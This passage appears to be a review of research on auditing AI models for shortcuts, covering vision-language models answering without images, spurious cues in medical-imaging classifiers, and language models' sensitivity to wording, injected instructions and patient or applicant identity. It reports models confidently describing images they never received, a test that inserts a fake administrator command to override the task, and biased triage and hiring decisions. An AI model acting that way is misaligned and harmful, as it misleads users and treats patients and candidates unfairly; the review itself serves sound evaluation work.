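| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20% | 43.9 / 65.5 | 49.2 / 65.9 | 37.9 / 77.8 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 25% | 47.9 / 76.0 | 49.6 / 68.0 | 44.6 / 81.0 |

The 70–80% figure makes the problem look larger than it is because it includes lucky guesses. Without images, GPT-5.1 kept 71% of its accuracy on MicroVQA, but only 57% of its accuracy above chance. Asadi and colleagues also write that in every case, the models' accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. By their own counts, this is not true of Gemini 3 Pro on the first two benchmarks.

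As a remedy, they drop every question that any of the three models answered correctly without its image, which removes about three quarters of each benchmark. Much of that is luck too, since with five options, at least one of three models guessing independently would answer correctly on 49% of the questions. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, slightly below chance, possibly because the filter leaves questions that the model guesses wrong from the text, and the model often keeps that guess after seeing the image. That would be excessive invariance, but confirming it would require comparing the individual answers with and without the images.

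Models do better in some other settings. On *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of real online consultations in China, frontier models scored between 23 and 35 on text alone, and adding the patients' pictures raised their scores by 14 to 20 points. The few specialized medical models that accept images gained less than 6 points.

### Letting the model say that the image is missing

The benchmark prompts in Asadi and colleagues' study told the models to select exactly one answer. A model that obeys will guess, and its guess doesn't show whether it would normally have noticed that the image was missing. The researchers tested this separately with 200 open-ended questions about images they never supplied. On average, the models described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for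 most models.

OpenAI measured the effect of the output rules directly. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of questions about scientific charts that its models tried to answer after the charts were removed.

| Output rules | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (such as "Only output an integer") | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized the formatting instruction over stating that it couldn't answer. This accounts for the difference between the two rows, but not the rise from 34% to 54% under lenient rules.

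Offering "Unknown" as one of the options is a weaker control. When Gu and colleagues put it in place of a wrong option, GPT-5's accuracy without the image rose from 37.7% to 42.9%. Had it chosen "Unknown" whenever it lacked the evidence, its score would have dropped towards zero. (They describe the rise as consistent across models, but o3's score fell from 37.7% to 34.3%.)

GPT-5.1 was less accurate when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked for its best guess than when they removed the image without comment. Benchmark designers often use the explicit instruction to find questions that don't need the image, so they will miss some of them.

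### Replacing the image instead of deleting it

A model that gives the same answer without the image may still have used the image when it had one. The text may have suggested the right answer and the image confirmed it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes this point and treats the comparison of the two answers as only a proxy. Replacing the image with a different one is a better test, because the new image can contradict what the text suggests. It also weakens the objection that the model is reacting to an unfamiliar kind of input, since the model again receives a question with an ordinary picture.

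Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and swapped each image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. They see this as a sign of brittle associations between images and answers. But a model that ignored the image would have kept its original answers and scored far lower, so the models evidently followed the new image about half the time. The remaining answers could be repeats of the original ones or new mistakes about images that were harder to read. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between these, but an auditor can tell them apart by counting how often the model repeats its original answer.

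An audit's result also depends on which image replaces the original. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a mixture of related, unrelated, blank and noise images, and measured ungrounded answer rates of 57% to 75%. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) distinguishes between kinds of replacement, and describes training models to decline when the image is blank, of the wrong kind, or of the right kind but not the one the question is about. Across ten base models, training reduced the rate of ungrounded answers from 45–88% to 3–18%, though the trained models also declined some questions whose image was valid. They no longer answered questions about blank images, and their remaining failures were concentrated on wrong images of the right kind, so an audit that used only blank images would have passed them.

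The oracle for that last case must be defined carefully. If a question asks whether an X-ray shows a fracture and the X-ray belongs to another patient, the model can't detect the mismatch unless the text reveals it, so describing the X-ray it received is reasonable. The auditor can count a failure if the question mentions something the picture plainly contradicts, or if the answer describes the original image instead of the one supplied.

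## Tracing a suspicious result to a particular shortcut in medical imaging

Suppose a classifier still outputs "pneumonia" after an auditor has masked the lungs in a chest X-ray. Something else in the picture must be producing the answer, but this test doesn't show what. It could be a letter printed in the corner, the patient's posture or the brightness of the border. To find out, the auditor has to test specific cues.

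1. The auditor writes down a hypothesis about one cue and the direction of its effect, such as "a marker in this hospital's style raises the pneumonia score".
2. They test for counterfactual invariance to that cue by making counterfactual edits, which are altered versions of real images in which only the cue changes.
3. They measure how far the score moves and compare this with the effect of equally large edits that leave the cue alone.
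4. They repeat the test on a positive control, a model known to use the cue, and on a negative control, a model known not to use it.

The last step checks the audit itself, because a result for the suspected model means little until the controls behave as expected.

| Positive control | Negative control | Suspected model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score moves | Score stays | Score moves | The model probably uses the cue |
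| Score moves | Score stays | Score stays | The model probably doesn't use the cue, at least on these images |
| Score stays | Score stays | Score stays | None, because the test can't detect the cue |
| Score moves | Score moves | Score moves | None yet, because the edit also affects models that don't use the cue |

### COVID-19 or the source of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected a problem with the training data. The groups had often taken COVID-positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources could predict the diagnosis.

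To investigate, they trained networks in the same manner as the published ones, using two datasets.

| | COVID-negative source | COVID-positive source |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | ChestX-ray14: 112,120 X-rays from one US hospital | GitHub-COVID: 408 X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications |
| Dataset II | PadChest: 96,270 X-rays from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | BIMCV-COVID-19+: 1,596 X-rays from several hospitals in the same region |

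Dataset I resembles the data used for the published models. Dataset II was meant to be fairer, because both of its sources came from one region and one research team. DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on held-out images from its own dataset and on images from the other one. They report the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random positive image above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

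| Network trained on | AUC on its own dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Measured as AUC above the chance level of 0.5, the first network lost 47% of its performance on the other dataset and the second lost 60%. A test on held-out images from the same dataset could not have revealed this. DeGrave and colleagues counted 312 COVID-positive images among the 408 in GitHub-COVID, so a model that recognized only which source an image came from would have an AUC of about 0.9996 on Dataset I.

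A drop on new data can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked two. Simpler networks did no better on the other dataset, so the size of the network did not explain the drop. The label might also have meant different things in the two datasets, because published X-rays tend to show visible disease, while a patient with clear lungs can still have a positive laboratory test. To check this, they counted the BIMCV images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The network trained with these labels still dropped from 0.97 to 0.74.

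### Finding the cues

DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a network's output. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Others highlighted laterality markers (letters that mark the patient's left or right side), arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart.

They also trained a generative adversarial network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and vice versa. One network alters images while another is trained to distinguish the altered images from real ones. Training also penalizes failure to recover the original image when an alteration is reversed, which discourages needless changes. The alterations made the lungs more or less opaque, a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed markers and changed the borders.

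Those alterations show only how the two sources differ. DeGrave and colleagues then gave the altered images to the classifiers, which usually switched to the opposite diagnosis. The altered features together were therefore enough to determine the output, but because the lungs and the markers had both changed, the test didn't show which of them mattered.

DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand to test the effects of the markers and the shoulder position separately. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and in another negative X-ray they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive images. For comparison, they made 1,000 edits with random patches of the same size. The network outputs log odds, which are converted here to probabilities.

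| Edit | Probability of COVID-19 before | After | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative marker on the positive X-ray | 99.995% | 98.8% | 0 of 1,000 |
| Positive marker on the negative X-ray | about 1 in a million | 49.8% | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders moved up in a negative X-ray | about 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% | 4 of 1,000 |

None of these edits flipped the label, but the one involving a printed letter lowered the network's confidence on the second image from near certainty to about 50%. The random patches make it unlikely that cutting and pasting alone explains the result. However, the table covers individual images, so it shows that the network can use these cues, but not how often they decide a diagnosis.

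### Why external data can share the shortcut

A model that relies on a shortcut can still do well on another hospital's images if the same cue predicts the disease there. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognize the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these networks had an AUC of at least 0.949 even on the dataset they weren't trained on. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore detect both cues in either dataset.

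A cue that a model detects in new data raises its score there only if the cue is associated with the same diagnosis as before. The image counts suggest that beam direction was associated with opposite diagnoses in the two datasets. In Dataset II, the beam entered from the front in 58% of images from the positive source and 5% from the negative source. In Dataset I, the figures were 26% and 40%. A model that had learned from Dataset II to treat a front-entry beam as a sign of COVID-19, and used nothing else, would do worse than guessing on Dataset I.

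Sex was related to the label in the same way in both datasets, since the share of women was about 8 percentage points lower in the positive source than in the negative one. But a model that used only sex would have an AUC of about 0.54, so sex could explain little of the AUC of 0.76. The patient's position is a stronger candidate, because DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in position in both datasets, and moving the shoulders had a large effect on the network.

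They conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the external performance came from shared cues. Measuring this would require removing those cues from the external images and recomputing the AUC.

Most groups had published instructions for building their models instead of the models themselves, so the team built and audited hundreds of variants, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The design of the network made little difference. The team's main advice was that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases, so that a model can't infer the diagnosis by recognizing the hospital.

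### Adding a disease to an X-ray

Fluid around a lung cannot be cut and pasted into an X-ray the way a printed letter can. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that adds such findings to an existing image. The tool combines RoentGen, a model that generates chest X-rays from text, with a general method for modifying images, and needs no further training. A user supplies an X-ray and a description of what to add. The tool encodes the image, adds noise, and then removes the noise guided by the description, so that most of the original anatomy remains.

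A radiologist and a radiology resident each judged 400 edited images without knowing which finding RoentMod was meant to add. They found 745 of the 800 (93%) realistic. The requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of cases for six conditions: an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (edema), fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), pneumonia, hernia and a lung mass. Emphysema and small nodules appeared in only 76% and 70% of cases, so Cooke and colleagues left them out of the later tests.

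Realistic edits can still change more than the requested condition. When that condition was edema, the readers also saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images, compared with 35% to 50% for the other conditions. The combination makes medical sense, since a failing heart often causes edema. But it complicates an audit, because a model that responds to the edit by raising its score for an enlarged heart may be right.

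Cooke and colleagues added a single finding to X-rays that had none and recorded how each model's scores changed for all six findings. In every model, the added finding changed the scores for unrelated ones. ElixrB showed some of the largest effects, with its scores for pneumonia and edema rising by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points.

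These shifts are in ranks, which can make a small change look large. If 60% of X-rays have a hernia score below 0.01 and 90% have one below 0.02, a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 is a jump of 30 percentile points, even though the score is still very low. Nearly half the images also show an enlarged heart that wasn't requested, which weakens any conclusion about the enlarged-heart score but can't explain why an added lung mass raises the hernia score. The fairest test is to compare the model's scores with what the readers saw in the edited images, as Cooke and colleagues did when they judged their own retrained model.

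They trained that model on X-rays from ChestX-ray14 and edited copies of them, so that the training data included images of the same patient with and without a finding. The table compares its AUC with that of an existing model trained only on real X-rays from the same collection.

| Finding | ChestX-ray14, real only | ChestX-ray14, real and edited | PadChest, real only | PadChest, real and edited |
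|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Edema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

The gains on PadChest, which neither model was trained on, are mostly small, and the score for lung masses fell slightly. Removing shortcuts may not account for all of the improvement. RoentGen was trained on another large collection, MIMIC-CXR, so its edits may also have added information about what these diseases look like.

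When the editing test was repeated, the retrained model no longer showed most of the unwanted responses, but it tended to underestimate one finding when another was present. Cooke and colleagues attribute the underestimation to the edited training images, each of which added a single finding. The model had apparently learned to treat one disease as evidence against another.

### Checking the audit on models with known targets

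Few audits include a proper positive control, because it is hard to know what a trained network uses. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* avoids this problem for COVID-19 X-rays by training networks, called "detectives", specifically to detect differences in contrast and sharpness. The researchers tested each detective twice before using it on real datasets. Five versions of one detective had AUCs of 0.49 to 0.56 on the first test, close to guessing, and separated the classes perfectly on the second, which contained the shortcut.

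Skin cancer classifiers need similar checks. In one earlier study, surgeons' pen marks on the skin reduced the share of harmless lesions that a certified network classified correctly from 84.1% to 45.8%. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested whether an audit can identify the features such a classifier uses. For positive controls, they used classifiers trained to detect one clinical feature, such as visible blood vessels, rather than planting artificial marks. They therefore knew in advance what the audit should find.

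The audit uses an image generator with seven settings, one for each feature in a checklist that dermatologists use. The auditor changes one setting from 0 to 1, keeps the other six and the starting noise fixed, and measures the change in the classifier's score. Only four settings raised their own feature more than any other setting raised it: pigment network, blood vessels, pigmentation, and regression structures (areas where part of the lesion has faded). Even these four changed other features. As measured by a separate model, the pigmentation setting raised a feature called blue-whitish veil by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation itself by only 3.2.

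Rahman and colleagues wrote a decision rule into their code before the first run. For each positive control, the knob for the trained feature had to have the largest significant positive effect from at least three of four starting points. The negative control was a classifier trained on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, so it had nothing real to learn about melanoma. Its largest effect had to be less than a quarter of the typical value for melanoma classifiers.

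The audit failed because the control for blue-whitish veil did not meet the rule from any of the four starting points, although the negative control and the pigmentation control did. The main cause was the veil control's training data. Rahman and colleagues had compared the quarter of images with the most veil to the quarter with the least, but almost no image showed any veil. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil and by 1.22 in blood vessels, so the classifier had probably learned to detect vessels. Turning the vessel knob moved its score four times as far as turning the veil knob.

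They then built better controls by pairing images that differed in one feature but were similar in the other six and had the same melanoma label. The audit identified the right feature in all 16 of these classifiers. But the same model had supplied the labels for both the controls and the generator, so a shared error could have made them agree. With labels from a second model, the audit identified the right feature in all 12 classifiers, covering three of the four features. The fourth, regression structures, had too few image pairs to test. These 28 successes are weaker evidence than 28 independent ones would be, because the four classifiers for each feature and label source shared their training pairs.

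One negative control was not enough. The first shuffled-label classifier had met the rule for negative controls largely because its scores hardly varied for any image. After Rahman and colleagues adjusted for this, its largest effect was 0.47 times that of the melanoma classifiers, well above the limit of 0.25. They trained 17 more shuffled-label classifiers. Across all 18, the significance test gave a positive result in 13% of the combinations of knob and starting point, compared with the at most 2.5% that a well-calibrated test should give at their threshold. Under the rule for positive controls, 4 of the 18 would have counted as pigmentation detectors.

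Some of these alarms reflect real responses rather than measurement errors. A network may respond consistently to darker skin even if it has learned nothing about melanoma, for instance because of features left over from its earlier training on everyday photographs. The significance test checks whether one network responds consistently across many images, but not whether it responds more strongly than networks with nothing to learn.

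To address this, Rahman and colleagues calculated a standardized margin:

$$\text{margin} = \frac{\text{effect of the target knob} - \text{largest effect of any other knob}}{\text{standard deviation of the classifier's scores on real images}}.$$

For pigment network and blood vessels, all 16 positive controls had larger margins than every shuffled-label classifier. For pigmentation, 7 of 8 did. For regression structures, the margins were near zero, so the audit's earlier success there looks weak. The researchers chose to measure margins after seeing the results, so this analysis needs confirmation on new classifiers.

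The pigmentation knob raised the score in all 15 actual melanoma classifiers trained on the main dataset and in all 6 trained on another. Adjusted for the spread of scores, the effect averaged 1.01 in the six main classifiers and 0.23 in the shuffled-label ones. Dermatologists also use pigmentation, so this effect isn't evidence of a shortcut. The scores also changed when only the overall colour of the image changed, which is a better candidate for a shortcut because lighting and cameras affect colour.

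### Features that a network contains but does not use

Counterfactual edits take a lot of work, so auditors often look inside the network first, with methods such as saliency maps and linear probes. A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict a concept, such as the patient's sex, from the activations of one layer. A related method, TCAV, finds the direction in a layer that separates images with a concept from random images, then checks how often a step in that direction would raise the score.

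Explanation methods can point to the wrong cue or miss the right one. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on a planted signal and tested whether common methods would expose it. Rahman and colleagues note that the methods did not do so reliably. They were least useful when the reader didn't already know what to look for, and some suggested that models relied on the signal when they didn't. This fits the COVID-19 case, where a highlighted corner was useful because the researchers recognized the marker there and then tested it.

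Rahman and colleagues also ran TCAV on their 16 matched controls, and it found the right feature in 11. A standard software version found it in none of the three controls they tried. Part of the problem was that in the last layers of two of the three network types, a step in a given direction has the same effect for every image, so a TCAV score there can only be 0 or 1.

A simple regression of the score on the measured features of real images got all 16 right, but the matching had made this easier by removing most of the correlation between features, the usual cause of errors in such a regression. On the melanoma classifiers, whose training images had correlated features, the regression pointed to blood vessels, whereas the knobs pointed to pigmentation.

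*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) explains why probes raise false alarms. Suppose one unit in a network outputs 1 for men and −1 for women, and sex and income have a correlation of 0.5 in the audit data. Income then accounts for $0.5^2$, or 25%, of the variation in that unit. A probe could partly predict income from the unit, even though it responds only to sex.

ICON considers all the concepts together. It divides the variation in a layer among the concepts and the outcome that the network predicts, and whatever it can't assign goes into an unexplained share:

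$$\sum_k \text{importance}(c_k) + \text{unexplained share} = 1,$$

where each $c_k$ is a concept or the outcome. When two concepts overlap, ICON gives the shared part to the stronger one. In the example, sex gets 100% and income gets nothing. This is a convention, because the data alone can't show which of two overlapping concepts the network uses. If a network used the weaker of two strongly correlated concepts, ICON could credit the wrong one.

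To test ICON, Rane and colleagues trained skin cancer classifiers on images in which they had added an artificial microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanomas. The importance ICON measured for the lens in the network's final output rose from about 0% to 43% as the classifiers relied on the lens more.

They then audited the clean classifier, which was trained on images without the lens, using images where the lens often accompanied melanoma. ICON gave the lens less than 1% in the last two layers, but the probe's score rose with the correlation in the audit images and reached 12% of the total across all concepts. The probe was probably predicting the lens from the network's representation of melanoma. Carelessly chosen audit images can therefore wrongly suggest that a network relies on a shortcut.

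The clean classifier's early layers contained information about the lens, since the lens was in the picture, but this information faded before the final layers. In a classifier that had learned the shortcut, it remained through to the output. A concept can therefore be decodable at some layer even if the output doesn't depend on it, so following it through several layers is more informative than testing one.

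Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to brain scans. One network distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In the ICON analysis, sex was the main explanation for the network's output, while a probe also implicated body mass index and other health measures. When they retrained the network on a sample in which sex no longer predicted drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The drop supports ICON's explanation, although a smaller training sample may also have contributed.

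A second network estimated people's age from their scans. After age itself, the probe ranked employment status highest, presumably because older people are more often retired. A statistical test that controlled for age and the other concepts found no sign that the network's estimate depended on employment. It found small dependencies on three other concepts, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age.

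About 22% of the variation in this network's output remained unexplained. The network may have used something not on the list of 30 concepts, or it may have encoded a listed concept in a way that ICON's linear method can't capture. ICON doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and it can't identify a cue that isn't on the list. Because ICON only measures correlations, Rane and colleagues recommend following up any concept it identifies with a targeted test.

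## Testing language models for dependence on wording, identity and signs of being tested

Changing one cue in a text takes far less work than adding fluid to an X-ray, so auditors of language models can run a targeted test on thousands of inputs. Deciding whether a changed answer is a fault is often harder. A typo in a maths problem doesn't change the correct answer, but a patient's sex can affect the correct diagnosis, and a sentence that looks irrelevant may still contain useful information.

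### Typos, stray punctuation and paraphrases

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made small edits to questions from eight standard benchmarks. A language model checked samples of the edited questions, and three experts also checked the kinds of edit most likely to do damage. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the question kept everything needed to answer it.

The table shows how much accuracy five of the eight models lost, in percentage points. Each figure is the loss from the most harmful edit of its kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

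| Model | Typos, split words and similar | Extra characters around the prompt | Added persona, emotion or explanation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Using the worst edit of each kind overstates the effect of a typical edit. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 2 points. The paper highlights a loss of about 21%, which matches the figure for the smallest Llama model with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around its prompt.

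A single kind of edit changed the ranking of the six models with downloadable weights in 63% of cases. This figure includes any swap, even one between two models with nearly equal scores.

Romanou and colleagues also measure how much of a model's unevenness comes from wording. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, across all versions of all questions. Its variance splits into two parts:

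$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \text{question}])}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \text{question})]}_{\text{between versions of a question}}$$

Differences between versions of the same question made up roughly half of the total variance for most of the downloadable models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. This share can be large even when few questions have unstable answers. Suppose a model always gets 90 of 100 questions right and gets each of the other 10 right in half of its versions. The total variance is 0.0475, of which 0.025 comes from differences between versions. Wording then accounts for 53% of the variance, although only one question in ten is unstable. The researchers ran each version only once, so the measured share also includes random variation, and they treat it as an upper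 limit.

### Irrelevant context and conflicting instructions

Testing a model with edits of a single strength shows whether it fails at that strength, but not how much editing it can tolerate. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) turned 100 school maths problems into 4,473 edited versions, using seven families of edits with five levels each. A model's collapse point is the first level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unedited problems.

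| Family of edits | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase or formatting | none | none | none | none |
| Typos and other noise | none | none | none | level 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | none | none | level 1 | none |
| Long, inessential detail | none | none | level 3 | none |
| Conflicting instructions | level 5 | level 5 | level 2 | level 4 |
| Question made unanswerable | level 3 | level 3 | level 3 | level 5 |

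The conflicting instructions range from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's command to override the task. Golsefid counts any departure from the original answer as an error. That is right if the added text comes from a document the model is reading, but obeying may be reasonable if the user wrote it. An auditor can therefore score the result only if the prompt makes clear who wrote the added text.

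The last family tests for excessive invariance, since the right response changes from giving a number to objecting to the question. Its five levels make a question unanswerable in different ways, so they don't form a scale of severity. The models flagged missing essential information in 92–95% of cases. When the problem rested on an impossible premise, the three commercial models flagged it in only 7–8% of cases and usually did the arithmetic anyway in the rest. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at maths, flagged it in 47%.

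Every prompt asked for a final number in a fixed format, which may have encouraged the models to answer, as strict output rules did in OpenAI's test with missing charts. But the models objected to missing information under the same instruction, so the format can't fully explain their answers. GPT-4o mini, one of the four tested models, also scored these responses, and Golsefid acknowledges that nobody has yet checked its scores against human judgement.

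De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, asked whether larger models are more stable. They had seven models solve 19 science and maths problems step by step, under eight relations:

- leaving the problem unchanged
- paraphrasing it
- reordering its facts
- lengthening it
- shortening it
- giving it an academic setting
- giving it a business setting
- adding a contrast with another scenario, as a control that may change the meaning

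They measured how closely the text of each solution resembled a reference solution, and called a response stable if this similarity changed by less than 0.05. Qwen3-30B was stable in 79.6% of comparisons and gpt-oss-20b in 27.0%. These percentages are consistent with 152 comparisons per model (19 problems times eight relations), so they appear to include the unchanged problem and the control.

The paper reports that larger models within a family tend to be less stable, but only the Qwen3 pair clearly fits this pattern. The larger gpt-oss model was more stable than the smaller one on all three robustness measures, with 64.5% of its responses stable. The two Hermes models gave mixed results and did not differ significantly. The method is also too noisy to establish whether larger models are less stable, because each model ran only once per version at a setting that adds randomness, and a correct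 solution worded differently can be scored as a change.

### Somebody else's pronoun

In *Brittlebench* and the two studies above, the edited questions mostly had a known answer. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, studied a choice that the text doesn't settle. In one example, a mechanic calls a customer to report that "BLANK had completed the repair", and the model fills the blank with "he" or "she". The researchers then added a sentence before this one, in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her" car will be ready. "Her" refers to the customer, so it isn't evidence of the mechanic's gender.

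All five models tended to repeat the gender of the first pronoun. Without the extra sentence, four of them made choices that correlated with how feminine people consider each role, but adding the sentence removed the correlation in almost every case. An audit using isolated sentences would therefore have reported a stereotype that hardly affects the same models' choices in a slightly longer text.

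Kumar and colleagues also report "irreducible" context dependence in 19% to 52% of 180 pairs of templates:

| Model | Share of template pairs |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39% |
| Phi-4 | 52% |

These figures give the share of pairs in which the model's choices can't be explained by a fixed tendency plus a shift caused by the first pronoun. They are not flip rates. A model that always copied the first pronoun would flip in every pair test but score 0% here, because one simple rule explains all its choices. A pair counts if the effect appears with either order of the two options. For gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of pairs qualified when the masculine pronoun came first in the list, but only 3% when the feminine one did.

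Neither pronoun is wrong, so a flip in this task is not an error in itself. The first pronoun might also influence people, and Kumar and colleagues note that finding out would require a human baseline.

### Swapping a patient's identity

Emergency departments sort patients by urgency on a five-level scale. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models do this for 9,346 cases built from a Boston hospital's records. Each case had two versions that differed in the patient's sex and first name. The assigned level changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1 Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron 3 Super, with the other three models in between.

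The direction of the flips matters as much as their number. DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned the less urgent level to the female version about 2.15 times as often as to the male one. Nemotron's flips went almost equally both ways, which looks more like general instability than bias against one sex. A check of group averages could have missed DeepSeek's imbalance, because its scores matched actual hospital admissions about equally well for men and women.

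For Gemini 3 Flash, 11.7% of pairs flipped. When the researchers removed name, age and sex, 0.5% flipped, close to the 0.4% that flipped when they reran the model. This was expected because removing those details makes the two versions almost identical, but it confirms that noise explains very little of the 11.7%.

Some flips could be medically justified, because Young and Matthews excluded only obstetric cases and 22 others as specific to one sex. Consistently treating women as less urgent is harder to justify. Young and Matthews cite a study in which women under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack died more than twice as often as men of the same age.

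The same researchers found no such bias in a later audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026). They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six pain cases of their own and 50 written by clinicians. Each case appeared with male and female patients of four races, with identity either stated or only suggested by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Pain severity ratings on a 0-to-10 scale were equivalent to within one point in every comparison.

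The result for opioids is less conclusive, because a smaller first study with four models could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often patients of different identities received them. Responses varied far more between models than with the patient's identity. The reference patient, a White man, received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

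This audit included a rerun baseline, which matters especially for opioid decisions. Young and Matthews cite work by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which a clinical model's decision changed in 8.7% of repeated runs overall, and in 17.9% when the decision was about caution with controlled substances.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes a larger audit by Omar and colleagues, which covered nine models and 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. That audit did find medically unsupported differences by race, housing, income and LGBTQIA+ identity. The two audits' findings are compatible, since they concern different decisions and mostly different models.

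An audit's result can also depend on which cue the auditor changes. In the triage audit, DeepSeek rated women as less urgent more often than it did men even when only the stated sex changed. Gemini showed this tendency only when the name changed as well, so an auditor who changed only the stated sex would have missed it.

### Swapping an applicant's name

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) showed 14 models a job posting and a candidate profile and asked for a one-word decision on whether to call the candidate. For each model, they compared 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically White.

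GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose candidates with White-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White-coded names, and seven favoured Black-coded names after correction for multiple testing, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, but GPT-3.5 Turbo is their only model from 2023 and may not represent other models of its time.

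The gap also leaves out most of the flips, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. For Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest gap, the decision differed in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Judging from the published figures, about 2,180 of these favoured the Black-coded name and 1,460 the White-coded one. Some of the flips were probably reactions to a particular name rather than to the group it suggests. Swapping names within a group would show how many.

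A finding of no bias in such a bare test may not carry over to a real hiring system. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first used simple prompts that told models not to discriminate, and found almost no gap by race or sex. When they added details a real recruiter might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. When gaps appeared, they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. The justifications in the models' written reasoning sounded neutral and did not reveal the bias.

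Part of the effect may come from the decision threshold, since demanding the top 10% can put more candidates near the cut-off. Either way, an employer who uses the demanding prompt gets the larger gap.

Removing names from résumés does not remove identity. Karvonen and Marks gave anonymous résumés an affiliation with either a historically Black college or a mostly White one, and the models again treated the two groups differently. Because the colleges' prestige could also explain this gap, the researchers used an unrelated set of texts to find a direction in the models' internal activity that separated Black from White candidates. Moving the activity to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction reduced the gap, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

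The direction of bias varies by setting. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that five models favoured women in a Japanese setting, even when told to disregard name and gender. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that 18 models could infer ethnicity from the languages, and gender from the hobbies, listed on anonymized résumés in Singapore. Résumés suggesting Chinese or White men did better than those suggesting Malay or Indian women.

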